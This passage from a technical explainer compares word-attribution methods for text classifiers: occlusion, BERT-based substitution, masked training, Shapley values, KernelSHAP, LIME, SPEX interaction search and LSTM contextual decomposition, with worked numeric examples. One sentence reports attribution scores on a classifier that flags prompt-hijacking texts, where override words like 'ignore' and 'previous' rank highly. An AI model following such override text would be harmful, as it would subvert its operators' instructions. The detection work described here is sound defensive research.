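The first factor depends only on how predictable the word is, and the second depends on how the classifier responds to the alternatives. In the example above, q is 0.30 and m is 0.29, so the score is 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.46. If the language model had assigned 0.86 to "not", 0.10 to "well" and 0.04 to "hardly", the score would have been 0.14 × 0.66 = 0.09, even with the same classifier. Near synonyms also lower the score, because the more weight "hardly" receives, the closer m comes to the original output.

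Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens on three datasets: SST, the film reviews; e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words; and MultiRC, which contains questions about paragraphs and has about 300 tokens per example. They also measured how much accuracy BERT-based classifiers lost when words were missing.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's best guess is the removed word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
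| Average probability of those correct guesses | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy lost with one word deleted (points) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy lost with one word replaced by BERT (points) | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy lost with about half the words deleted (points) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

When BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the word's score on the probability scale can't exceed 0.19. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT restored "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963, and all three scored near zero. A score that describes the classifier should change when the classifier changes, but these scores stayed near zero each of the three times the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Across SST-2, randomising that layer reversed the sign of 62 per cent of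 the averaged scores and 71 per cent of the deletion scores.

They also reproduced Kim and colleagues' deletion-curve result, but averaging came last of four methods when the test deleted words instead of replacing them with BERT's suggestions. On all three datasets, plain deletion agreed better with the words people marked, though such agreement again measures plausibility.

The limit of 1 − q applies to probabilities, but both papers computed their scores in log-odds. Suppose a word has q = 0.98, and the classifier's output is 0.999 with the word and 0.01 with any substitute. The averaged score is 0.02 in probability but 3.1 in log-odds. If the original word were never restored, the log-odds score would be 11.5. The distortion is therefore serious on either scale, but a predictable word can still score well above zero in log-odds if the classifier is very confident.

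A defender of averaging could also accept the low score. Harbecke and Alt describe their measure as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. If the rest of the sentence already implies "hot", the word adds almost nothing, so a score near zero is correct by that definition, though it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier responds to "hot". Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. As Pham and colleagues point out, the remaining substitutes for a highly predictable word are all very unlikely, so the classifier would again receive odd sentences.

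They suggest scoring whole phrases instead. If all of "hot air balloons" is removed, the language model can't use two of the words to predict the third. Replacement also helped more when many words were missing. LIME deletes about half the words in each of its altered copies, and filling the gaps with BERT's best guesses gave small but consistent improvements in tests that retrain the classifier, but did not improve agreement with human annotators.

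Pham and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that deleting one word is mostly harmless, so single-word scores don't need realistic substitutes. The figures don't fully support this, because accuracy changes only when the label flips, while word scores measure changes in confidence. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", the filler token didn't change the label but gave a comma a score of 0.089.

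### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

A text with a word missing or masked is often out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Critics of occlusion usually object that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reject that argument. They say the cause is unambiguous for a given trained classifier, since replacing the word changed the output. How the output would have changed if the altered text had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

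Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the scores don't mean what people expect. They call such scores socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. A reader who sees a high score assumes that the classifier learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. But training data can't determine the output for a kind of input it never contained. That output depends heavily on the network's random starting values, the order of the training examples and the settings its developers chose.

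A word's score can depend on how the classifier happens to treat the replacement. For example, suppose a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and each word is scored by replacing it with the mask token. The score is then the output for the word minus the output for the mask token alone. The mask token's output is the same for every word, and the classifier learned nothing about it from the dictionary. If the classifier gives "decent" a 0.70 probability of being positive, the word scores +0.20 when a training run happens to produce 0.50 for the mask token, but −0.20 when another run produces 0.90, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

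The argument is strongest in this extreme case, where no words remain. When one word of a 20-word review is masked, the other 19 still constrain the output. Random influences should matter more as more words are removed, so they are a greater problem for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and LIME than for leave-one-out.

### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase and colleagues address this by training the classifier on altered texts as well. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. Classifiers trained this way lost up to 22.9 points less accuracy when words were missing, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared. With 80 per cent of the tokens removed, the attention mask was still 2.2 points better than zero vectors.

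The training also changed the results of explanation tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a random search for the most important words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.56 on ordinary classifiers and 0.32 on those trained with altered copies. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to find some set of words whose removal pushes an ordinary classifier's confidence to an extreme. If they are right, much of the higher score is due to the classifier's erratic behaviour on damaged texts.

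Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a more thorough version for the mask token. Pretraining for BERT-like models usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of tokens, while deletion curves and similar tests mask up to 100 per cent, and fine-tuning may erase what a model learned about the mask token. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and mask that share of its tokens at random.

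The researchers applied the recipe to two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Average performance on intact texts didn't fall. On fully masked texts, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masks did at least about as well as that. The researchers also used a statistical test to check whether the networks' internal values differed between masked test texts and randomly masked validation texts. The test consistently found no difference only for the classifiers trained with masks, though this doesn't prove that there was none.

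Next they measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring words step by step, recomputing the scores after each step, and taking the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A larger area is better. On SST-2, leave-one-out reached 51.6 per cent, against 31.8 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from an empty input to the real one. On bAbI-2, an artificial reading task, both methods scored about 40. Ranking words by the size of their leave-one-out scores and ignoring the signs cut the SST-2 result from 51.6 to 16.6.

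These numbers don't show that the new training made the scores more faithful, because the researchers didn't take the same measurement on ordinary classifiers, where they consider it invalid. Leave-one-out also has an advantage in this test, since both its scores and the test rely on masking.

Masked training doesn't make predictable words score highly either. A classifier minimises its loss on a masked text by giving each label the probability it has among all texts that share the remaining words. Averaging over substitutes computes nearly the same thing, except that here the classifier has to learn it. If "hot" is obvious from "air balloons", a well-trained classifier will give much the same output with "hot" masked, and the word will score close to zero. Since no outside language model has filled the gap, the low score accurately reflects that the classifier itself can predict the label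 without the word.

In their 2026 paper on interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, such as masking tokens, to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires these interventions to be "training-supported", meaning that the model was trained on the altered inputs or its developers explicitly prepared it for them in another way.

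Leave-one-out automatically meets the agreement condition for single words, because each score is the measured effect of masking that word. Agreement is a real test only when someone uses the scores to predict the effect of masking several words. For single words, faithfulness depends only on validity, and an ordinary fine-tuned classifier fails that condition no matter how carefully anyone measures the scores. The definition is therefore stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

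Their own model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to reconstruct masked text, so masks were part of its training from the start. They report that adding a layer of human-readable concepts, which serves a different kind of explanation, made the model slightly worse, and that the loss did not grow with scale. They give no separate figure for any loss in performance from masking.

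### The price of the remedy

For classifiers, the measurable drawbacks are moderate. Hase and colleagues' training doubled the number of inputs per batch and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. Up to three in five of their training runs of the larger RoBERTa were unstable on two artificial tasks.

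The more serious drawback of retraining is that the word scores then explain a different classifier. It has different weights and responds differently to incomplete texts, as the fall in comprehensiveness from 0.56 to 0.32 shows. This isn't a problem if the developers deploy the new classifier, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar insist that the deployed model and the measured model be the same. But a hospital that kept its old triage classifier and computed word scores on a retrained copy would be explaining the copy's decisions. Retraining also can't help an auditor who wants to know why the old classifier turned someone away last year, or a customer of a commercial service who has no access to the weights.

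For classifiers without this training, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token. Neither makes a missing word neutral. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) points out that a transformer's response to a masked, hidden or deleted token also depends on the token's position. The paper proposes recalibrating the classifier's outputs for incomplete inputs without changing its weights. This requires the logits, which many commercial language models don't provide.

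## Words that duplicate or need each other

Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so it can miss words that a classifier depends on even when the replacement causes no problems. Suppose two toy classifiers respond only to the words a and b. One outputs 1 if the text contains either word, and the other outputs 1 only if the text contains both. We write f for a classifier's output on whichever of these words remain.

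| | Either word is enough | Only both together are enough |
|---|---|---|
| f(a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| f(a) | 1 | 0 |
| f(b) | 1 | 0 |
| f(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores of a and b | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Second difference | −1 | +1 |

When either word is enough for an output of 1, deleting one word leaves the other in place and the output stays at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of 0, although deleting both would lower the output to 0. When the classifier needs both words, deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each word then scores 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1.

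A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over all orders of adding the words one by one. With two words, there are two orders. If either word is enough, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If the classifier needs both, the second one added produces the whole increase. Each word's average is 1/2 in both cases, so Shapley values divide up the output correctly but don't distinguish duplicates from words that need each other.

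The second difference does distinguish them. It is

f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

which is the effect of a when b is present minus its effect when b is absent. A value of −1 means that a loses its effect once b is there, and +1 means that a has an effect only if b is there. This is the simplest measure of an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to.

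A word's Shapley value can also be 0 even though the classifier depends on it. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*, which presents a method for finding interactions in long texts. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "positive" if the sentence contains both "never" and "fails" or neither of them, and 0 if it contains only one. Each word lowers the output by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1, and the second difference for the pair is +2.

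### Averaging over subsets

For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i compares the output with and without i for every subset S of the other words:

score(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

Here |S| is the number of words in S. The weights give every subset size the same total weight. Leave-one-out uses only the term where S contains all the other words, and that term has a weight of 1/n.

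The earlier example "not worth it" shows the difference. Its table of invented probabilities omitted only the text "worth", so we set the probability of "negative" for that text to 0.25. The three words can be added in six orders. "Worth" comes first in two, where it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.25. It follows only "not" in one (+0.20), only "it" in one (−0.25), and both words in two (+0.15 each). Its average effect over the six orders is −0.04.

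| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| worth | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| it | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values add up to the difference between the scores for the full text (0.95) and the empty one (0.50), while the leave-one-out scores add up to more than twice that. But the Shapley value of −0.04 for "worth" is an average of opposite effects, since the word makes the text more negative after "not" and less negative when "not" is absent. The leave-one-out score is the right measure of what happens when "worth" is removed from this text.

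The calculation requires the output for every subset of the words, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that its running time grows exponentially with the number of words. Three words have 8 subsets, and 20 words have about a million. A 40-word triage note has 1.1 trillion, which would take more than 800 years at 24 milliseconds per run.

### Estimating the average by regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same values. Their method, KernelSHAP, runs the classifier on many subsets of the words and then fits a formula that predicts each output by adding up a constant and one number per remaining word. Those numbers are the scores. A subset that keeps k of the n words has the weight

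(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) × k × (n − k) )

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, so the formula has to match the classifier exactly on those two.

With two words, the KernelSHAP scores must add up to 1 in either toy classifier. The regression then minimises the squared errors on the texts "a" and "b", which gives each word a score of 1/2. With ten words, a subset that keeps or drops just one word has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five words has a weight of only 0.0014. Nearly empty texts count as much as nearly full ones, and a duplicated word can show its effect in the nearly empty ones. KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every subset, and an estimate if it uses a sample.

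*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which also fits a linear formula to the outputs for many subsets but gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. This pulls its scores towards those of leave-one-out. In the toy classifiers, if the empty text has a weight of 0.1, the other three texts have a weight of 1, and we omit the penalty that LIME adds to keep scores small, the best fit gives each word 0.15 when either word is enough and 0.85 when the classifier needs both. Leave-one-out gives 0 and 1 respectively, and KernelSHAP gives 0.5 in both cases.

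Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and that its scores need not add up to the classifier's output. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights strongly affects how credit for non-linear effects is divided. Giving more weight to similar texts, as LIME does, is still reasonable because texts missing most of their words are the least like the training data. KernelSHAP relies heavily on those texts. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP is only as correct as the classifier outputs it uses for incomplete inputs, so the choice of replacement for missing words matters at least as much as it does for leave-one-out.

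In Delaunay's experiments, KernelSHAP used up to 512 subsets per text. On the fast decision models this took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds, with four requests running in parallel and repeated texts run only once. The estimates had not fully settled at 512 subsets. On ten test inputs, the rankings from 512 and 1,024 subsets had a correlation of 0.84 when the model chose among three classes and 0.81 when it answered a yes/no question. With 128 subsets instead of 512, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.63.

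### Planted rules in decision models

Researchers rarely know which words a trained classifier treats as duplicates, so Delaunay added code words such as "velvet" to notes that the models would otherwise have called "immediate" with a probability below 0.02. In addition to the earlier rule with a single code word, Delaunay told the model to answer "immediate" under one rule if the note contained either of two code words, under another if it contained any of three, and under a third only if it contained both of two. The rule stayed fixed while the scoring methods removed words from the note.

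Each of the 86 cases had a three-class question and a yes/no question. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rule in 34 per cent of its 172 evaluations. The others, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, did so in 88 to 97 per cent. Delaunay computed word scores with the four smaller models and counted only evaluations in which the model had followed the rule. For each evaluation, he took as many top-scored words as there were code words that mattered and measured what share of them were code words.

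| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One code word, in different capitalisation | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One code word, with a decoy in the note | 24 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

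The pattern matches the toy classifiers. Leave-one-out ranks the code words correctly when there is only one or when the model needs both. It fails when they duplicate each other, though not completely, because real outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. Deleting either of two duplicate code words left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999, but even a drop of a few thousandths can put a word at the top of the ranking if the other words matter less. LIME did worst with three alternative code words. The output then falls only for subsets that lack all three, and LIME tends to give less weight to subsets with more words missing.

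A method that misses a duplicate also does worse on deletion tests. Under the two-alternative rule, leave-one-out had a comprehensiveness of 0.46, compared with 0.72 for KernelSHAP, because removing the words leave-one-out scored highest often left a working code word in the note.

The test has to be restricted to cases where the model followed the rule, because a code word that did not affect the model's output is not a correct answer for any scoring method. The perfect scores therefore apply only to clean, strong dependences. The sample is also small. The compliance rates imply about 530 successful evaluations for these four models, but the table covers 148. A prompt rule about a nonsense word may also differ from duplication that a classifier learned in training, where two symptoms might overlap only partly and many other words contribute.

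### Where leave-one-out did better

On more ordinary inputs, the ranking of the methods depended on the test. Delaunay used the smallest model and 100 inputs that fell between artificial and natural, consisting of triage notes assembled from templates and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Leave-one-out agreed best with the words that ought to matter. The ranges below cover both types of question and include only inputs the model classified correctly.

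| Share of top-scored words that were | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the decisive clinical sentences | 55–56% | 50–52% | 48–49% | 33–34% |
| marked as evidence by people (e-SNLI) | 58–59% | 55–58% | 53–57% | 22% |

He attributes this to the notes having only one or two decisive findings, so that deleting a key medical word has a direct effect, while Shapley values spread credit over the words around it. One of his examples suggests another reason. A note described a woman who had been "seizing continuously" and had very low blood pressure and clammy skin, and the model gave a probability of 0.968 that she needed immediate care. Leave-one-out gave "seizing" 0.20 and no other word more than 0.05. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" 0.27 and picked up a second warning sign, "clammy", at 0.09. But it also gave 0.22 to "emergency", which comes from the stock phrase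 "presents to the emergency department" and doesn't describe the patient's condition. The word may have scored highly because it pushes the model towards "immediate" when most of the note has been removed.

A third comparison gave a similar result. In texts that a 9-billion-parameter model flagged as attempts to hijack an AI system, typical command words such as "ignore" and "previous" made up 33 per cent of the top words under leave-one-out and 9 per cent under KernelSHAP.

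All three comparisons measure plausibility, or something close to it, because they check the scores against words that people expected to matter. In Delaunay's deletion tests, leave-one-out came last, behind LIME and KernelSHAP. On the three-class e-SNLI question, its comprehensiveness was 0.59, against 0.66 for both other methods. The area under its deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.32, against 0.24 for LIME and 0.20 for KernelSHAP. These tests remove several words at once, as LIME and KernelSHAP do when computing their scores, which gives those methods some advantage.

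Delaunay repeated the tests, replacing each removed word with the string "[MASK]". For the same question, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.58 and leave-one-out's from 0.59 to 0.53. He takes this as a sign that the placeholder is out of distribution for these decoder models, which never saw it in pretraining. Better evidence is that the random ranking's comprehensiveness rose from 0.20 to 0.30, so replacing arbitrary words with "[MASK]" disturbed the model more than deleting them. Deletion therefore seems better for these models.

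### Telling alternatives from joint conditions

After finding the code words, Delaunay tested whether second differences reveal the rule that connects them. To limit the number of runs, he computed them only among the highest-scored words, with at most 64 subsets per text. He compared three versions. One takes the second difference with all other words in place. Another, the Shapley interaction index, averages it over all subsets of the other words, again with every subset size counting equally. The third, modelled on a method called ArchDetect, also averages second differences and did almost exactly as well as the index, so the table leaves it out. A success means the method identified the right pairs and gave their interaction the right sign.

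| Rule | Scale | Full text only | Average over subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | Probability | 79% | 82% |
| Either of two | Log-odds | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | Probability | 4% | 57% |
| Any of three | Log-odds | 4% | 89% |
| Both of two | Probability | 96% | 100% |
| Both of two | Log-odds | 92% | 92% |

The 4 per cent follows from the arithmetic. If any one of the code words a, b and c is enough, then with c present the second difference for a and b is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Here c hides the duplication between a and b, just as one duplicate hides the other from leave-one-out. Without c, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the average over both contexts is −1/2, which has the right sign for duplicates.

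Log-odds helped with alternatives because probabilities saturate near 1. They did slightly worse for joint conditions because they magnify small fluctuations in probabilities near 0. The choice of scale can even create an interaction, so a claim that two words interact should state the scale. Suppose two words each add 3 to the log-odds, starting from 0. The second difference is 0 in log-odds. In probabilities, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.953 with either word and 0.998 with both, so the second difference is −0.41. The words look like duplicates on this scale only because the first leaves little probability for the second to add.

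### Searching long texts for interactions

Checking every pair of words takes 821 runs of the classifier for a 40-word text and 45,151 for a 300-word text. A 300-word text also contains about 4.5 million triples. Methods for long texts have to assume that most of these interactions are negligible.

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and that each involves few words, usually fewer than five. They describe the classifier's outputs on all subsets S by one coefficient for each group of words T:

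F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × sum over S of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) × f(S)

For the two toy classifiers, F for the pair is a quarter of the second difference, so F is −1/4 if either word is enough and +1/4 if both are necessary. In longer texts, F for a pair is a quarter of its average second difference over all subsets of the other words.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every group. It chooses which words to mask according to an error-correcting code, a technique that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Across related masks, each interaction changes sign in a pattern determined by its words. A decoding algorithm uses this pattern to identify the words, estimates the interaction's size, subtracts its effect from the data and repeats. If many interactions are large, their patterns overlap and the decoding can fail.

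The number of runs is high even for short texts and grows slowly with length. In the main experiments, it was 21,504 for texts of 12 to 36 words and 35,328 for texts of 216 to 466 words. At 24 milliseconds per run, 35,328 runs would take 14 minutes.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the output for 10,000 random subsets of a review's words. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output. Each group in the table contains 20 reviews. The "all pairs" column shows results for a formula with a term for every word and every pair of words, which required too much computation for longer reviews.

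| Words in the review | KernelSHAP | LIME | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |

Single-word scores account for much of this classifier's behaviour, and pairs of words account for most of the rest. In reviews of 32 to 63 words, interactions among three or more words improved the fit by only 0.03. KernelSHAP's negative values are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values are meant to divide up one output, not to predict others. The random subsets lack about half of the words on average, so a good fit shows that SPEX describes how the classifier responds to reviews with many words missing. It doesn't show how well SPEX describes the response to small edits.

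SPEX can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found that an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the model was responding to the famous original puzzle. That is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

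Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by adding an assumption. They had noticed that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words. For the largest interactions, more than 80 per cent of the groups left after dropping one word were also among the largest. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on randomly masked copies of the text.
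2. Train gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the classifier's outputs from the masks.
3. Calculate the coefficients F from the trees and keep the largest.

For a 256-word review, the tests used about 4,100 to 16,400 runs. Across four datasets, the fit was 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear formula's with single-word scores. Total time fell by less than the number of runs did, about threefold for DistilBERT, because training the trees also takes time.

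The trees did poorly on artificial functions that had large interactions but no smaller effects among the same inputs. The idealised "never fails" classifier is such a function, because its coefficients for "never" and "fails" alone are both 0. Real classifiers probably treat "fails" as negative in most contexts, which would give the trees a single-word effect to start from.

Neither method has been tested much against known answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators didn't mark how those sentences combine, so the agreement can't confirm the interactions themselves. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets. The output is also hard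 to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to describe one prediction well, and they concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single-word scores.

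## Contextual decomposition of an LSTM

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the searches for interactions all compare a classifier's output on a text with its output on altered copies. Contextual decomposition (CD) uses only the original text, so it needs no replacement for a missing word. It splits the network's internal values into a relevant and an irrelevant part at every step as an LSTM processes the text. One pass through the network gives the score of one phrase of any length, so scoring every word of an n-word text takes n passes. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, therefore class CD, like occlusion, as computationally demanding.

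### The LSTM equations

At step t, the network receives the vector x_t of the current word and the state h_(t−1) left by the words before it. It calculates six quantities:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_(t−1) + b_f) |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_(t−1) + b_i) |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_(t−1) + b_o) |
| New content | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_(t−1) + b_g) |
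| Memory | c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t |
| State | h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t) |

Training determines the matrices W and V and the biases b, which are the same at every step. The sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), gives values between 0 and 1, so a gate sets what fraction of a value passes through. The function tanh gives values between −1 and 1. Each quantity is a list of numbers, one per unit of the network, and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The memory and state start at zero. After the last word, T, a final matrix W converts the state into logits, z = W h_T.

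CD writes the state and the memory as sums of a relevant and an irrelevant part:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t

All four parts start at zero, and fixed rules compute them at each step from their values at the previous step. After the last step, z = Wβ_T + Wγ_T, and the phrase's score is Wβ_T.

When the network reads "worth" after "not", the state already contains information from "not", which affects the gates and the new content. CD's rules separate these influences by expanding the LSTM's multiplications. If i_t and g_t are each written as a sum with one term per source, their product expands into smaller products, each with known sources. Because σ and tanh aren't additive, CD first has to turn their outputs into sums.

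### Splitting a gate's value among its inputs

For a chosen phrase, a gate has three inputs: V β_(t−1) from the phrase, V γ_(t−1) from the rest of the text, and the bias. The term W x_t is added to the first input if the current word belongs to the phrase, and to the second otherwise.

Suppose a tanh has just two inputs, 1 and −2, so its output is tanh(−1) = −0.762. Murdoch and colleagues divide this output in the same way as Shapley values, by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all orders. Here, however, the calculation applies to a single tanh, not to the whole network. With two inputs, the share of y₁ is

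L(y₁) = ½ × ( [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)] )

| Order | Share of 1 | Share of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 0.762 | −1.523 |
| −2 first | 0.202 | −0.964 |
| Average | 0.482 | −1.244 |

The averages add up to −0.762, the actual output.

Removing the input of 1 would change the output from −0.762 to −0.964, so occlusion would give it a score of 0.202, which is its contribution when it is added last. CD averages that figure with 0.762, its contribution when it is added first, so the two methods measure different things even in a network this small. CD's shares always add up to the output, unlike the two removal effects, 0.202 and −1.523. However, a share can lie outside the range of the function, as −1.244 does here.

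The same averaging works for σ, but because σ(0) is 0.5, the recorded changes add up to the gate's value minus 0.5, and the missing 0.5 has to be assigned somewhere. Murdoch and colleagues report better results when the bias always comes first. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a code collection that includes an adapted version of Murdoch's program, accordingly assigns the bias σ(b), which includes the 0.5. The phrase and the rest of the text then share the remainder by averaging over their two orders.

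Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that when the bias is always added first, its share stays the same however large the other inputs are. For example, a gate with a bias of 1 and a phrase input of 3 has the value σ(4) = 0.982. With the bias first, the phrase's share is σ(4) − σ(1) = 0.982 − 0.731 = 0.251. Averaging over both orders raises it to 0.352. Switching to the full average changed Jumelet and colleagues' numbers but not their conclusions.

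### Assigning the products

Each gate is now a sum of three shares. Let P stand for the phrase, R for the rest of the text and b for the bias, so that i_t = i_P + i_R + i_b, and likewise for f_t and g_t. Multiplying out i_t × g_t gives nine products, which CD assigns as follows:

| | g_P | g_R | g_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| i_P | phrase | remainder | phrase |
| i_R | remainder | remainder | remainder |
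| i_b | phrase | remainder | remainder |

A product counts towards the phrase if it involves the phrase and nothing from the rest of the text. When a bias is multiplied by a term from the phrase or the remainder, the product goes to the same part as that term. The 2018 paper assigns the product of two biases to the remainder, though later versions changed this.

The old memory has two parts, so f_t × c_(t−1) gives six more products. By the same principle, the phrase gets f_P × β^c_(t−1) and f_b × β^c_(t−1). Of the 15 products in total, five go to the phrase:

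β^c_t = (f_P + f_b) × β^c_(t−1) + i_P × g_P + i_P × g_b + i_b × g_P

The other ten make up γ^c_t, which therefore equals c_t − β^c_t. When the current word is outside the phrase, the same formula applies, but W x_t counts as part of R. The phrase's contribution can still change at such a step, because its earlier contribution remains in the memory and the state.

To get from the memory to the state, CD splits tanh(c_t) between the two parts by averaging, as above, and multiplies both shares by the whole output gate:

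β_t = o_t × L(β^c_t)

γ_t = o_t × L(γ^c_t)

Murdoch and colleagues could also have split the output gate, but they found that this didn't improve their results. Their choice to leave it whole, like the rule that puts the bias first, is based on experiments rather than a derivation.

Every split is exact, so the two parts add up to the logit, apart from rounding. (If the final layer has its own bias, that bias belongs to neither part.) Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured the discrepancy in a language model with 400 units and found an average relative error below 0.00001. However, an exact total doesn't show that the division between phrase and remainder is right.

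### The two words "not worth"

A network with a single unit is enough to show all the steps. Suppose it reads only "not worth", and someone wants the score of "worth" for the class "positive". All numbers are invented. Reading "not" has left the memory at −0.5. At "worth", the input gate and the new content have these inputs and shares:

| | From "worth" | From "not" | From the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
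| Input gate: inputs | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input gate: shares | 0.231 | −0.231 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New content: inputs | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| New content: shares | 0.482 | −1.244 | 0 | −0.762 |

The network adds 0.5 × (−0.762) = −0.381 to its memory. CD attributes two of the products, 0.231 × 0.482 and 0.5 × 0.482, to "worth". They add up to 0.352, which leaves a remainder of −0.733.

To keep the example short, let the forget gate be 0.8 and the output gate 0.6 regardless of the words. The old memory contributes 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, all of it from "not". The new memory is −0.781, made up of 0.352 for "worth" and −1.133 for the rest. Splitting tanh(−0.781) = −0.653 gives shares of 0.249 and −0.902. The output gate multiplies both shares by 0.6. If the final layer multiplies the state by 5, the logit is −1.96, made up of 0.75 for "worth" and −2.71 for the rest.

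Replacing either word with a zero vector gives the network's actual responses, for comparison:

| Words the network receives | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|
| not worth | −1.96 |
| only "not" | −1.73 |
| only "worth" | 1.52 |
| neither | 0 |

Occlusion gives "worth" a score of −1.96 − (−1.73) = −0.23, while CD gives it +0.75. The signs differ because the two methods assign one product differently. "Worth" opens the input gate further, from 0.269 to 0.5, which lets in more of the negative content from "not". Occlusion includes the product of these two shares, 0.231 × (−1.244) = −0.287, in the score of "worth" because removing the word also removes the product. CD puts it in the remainder because "not" is involved.

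### What the relevant part measures

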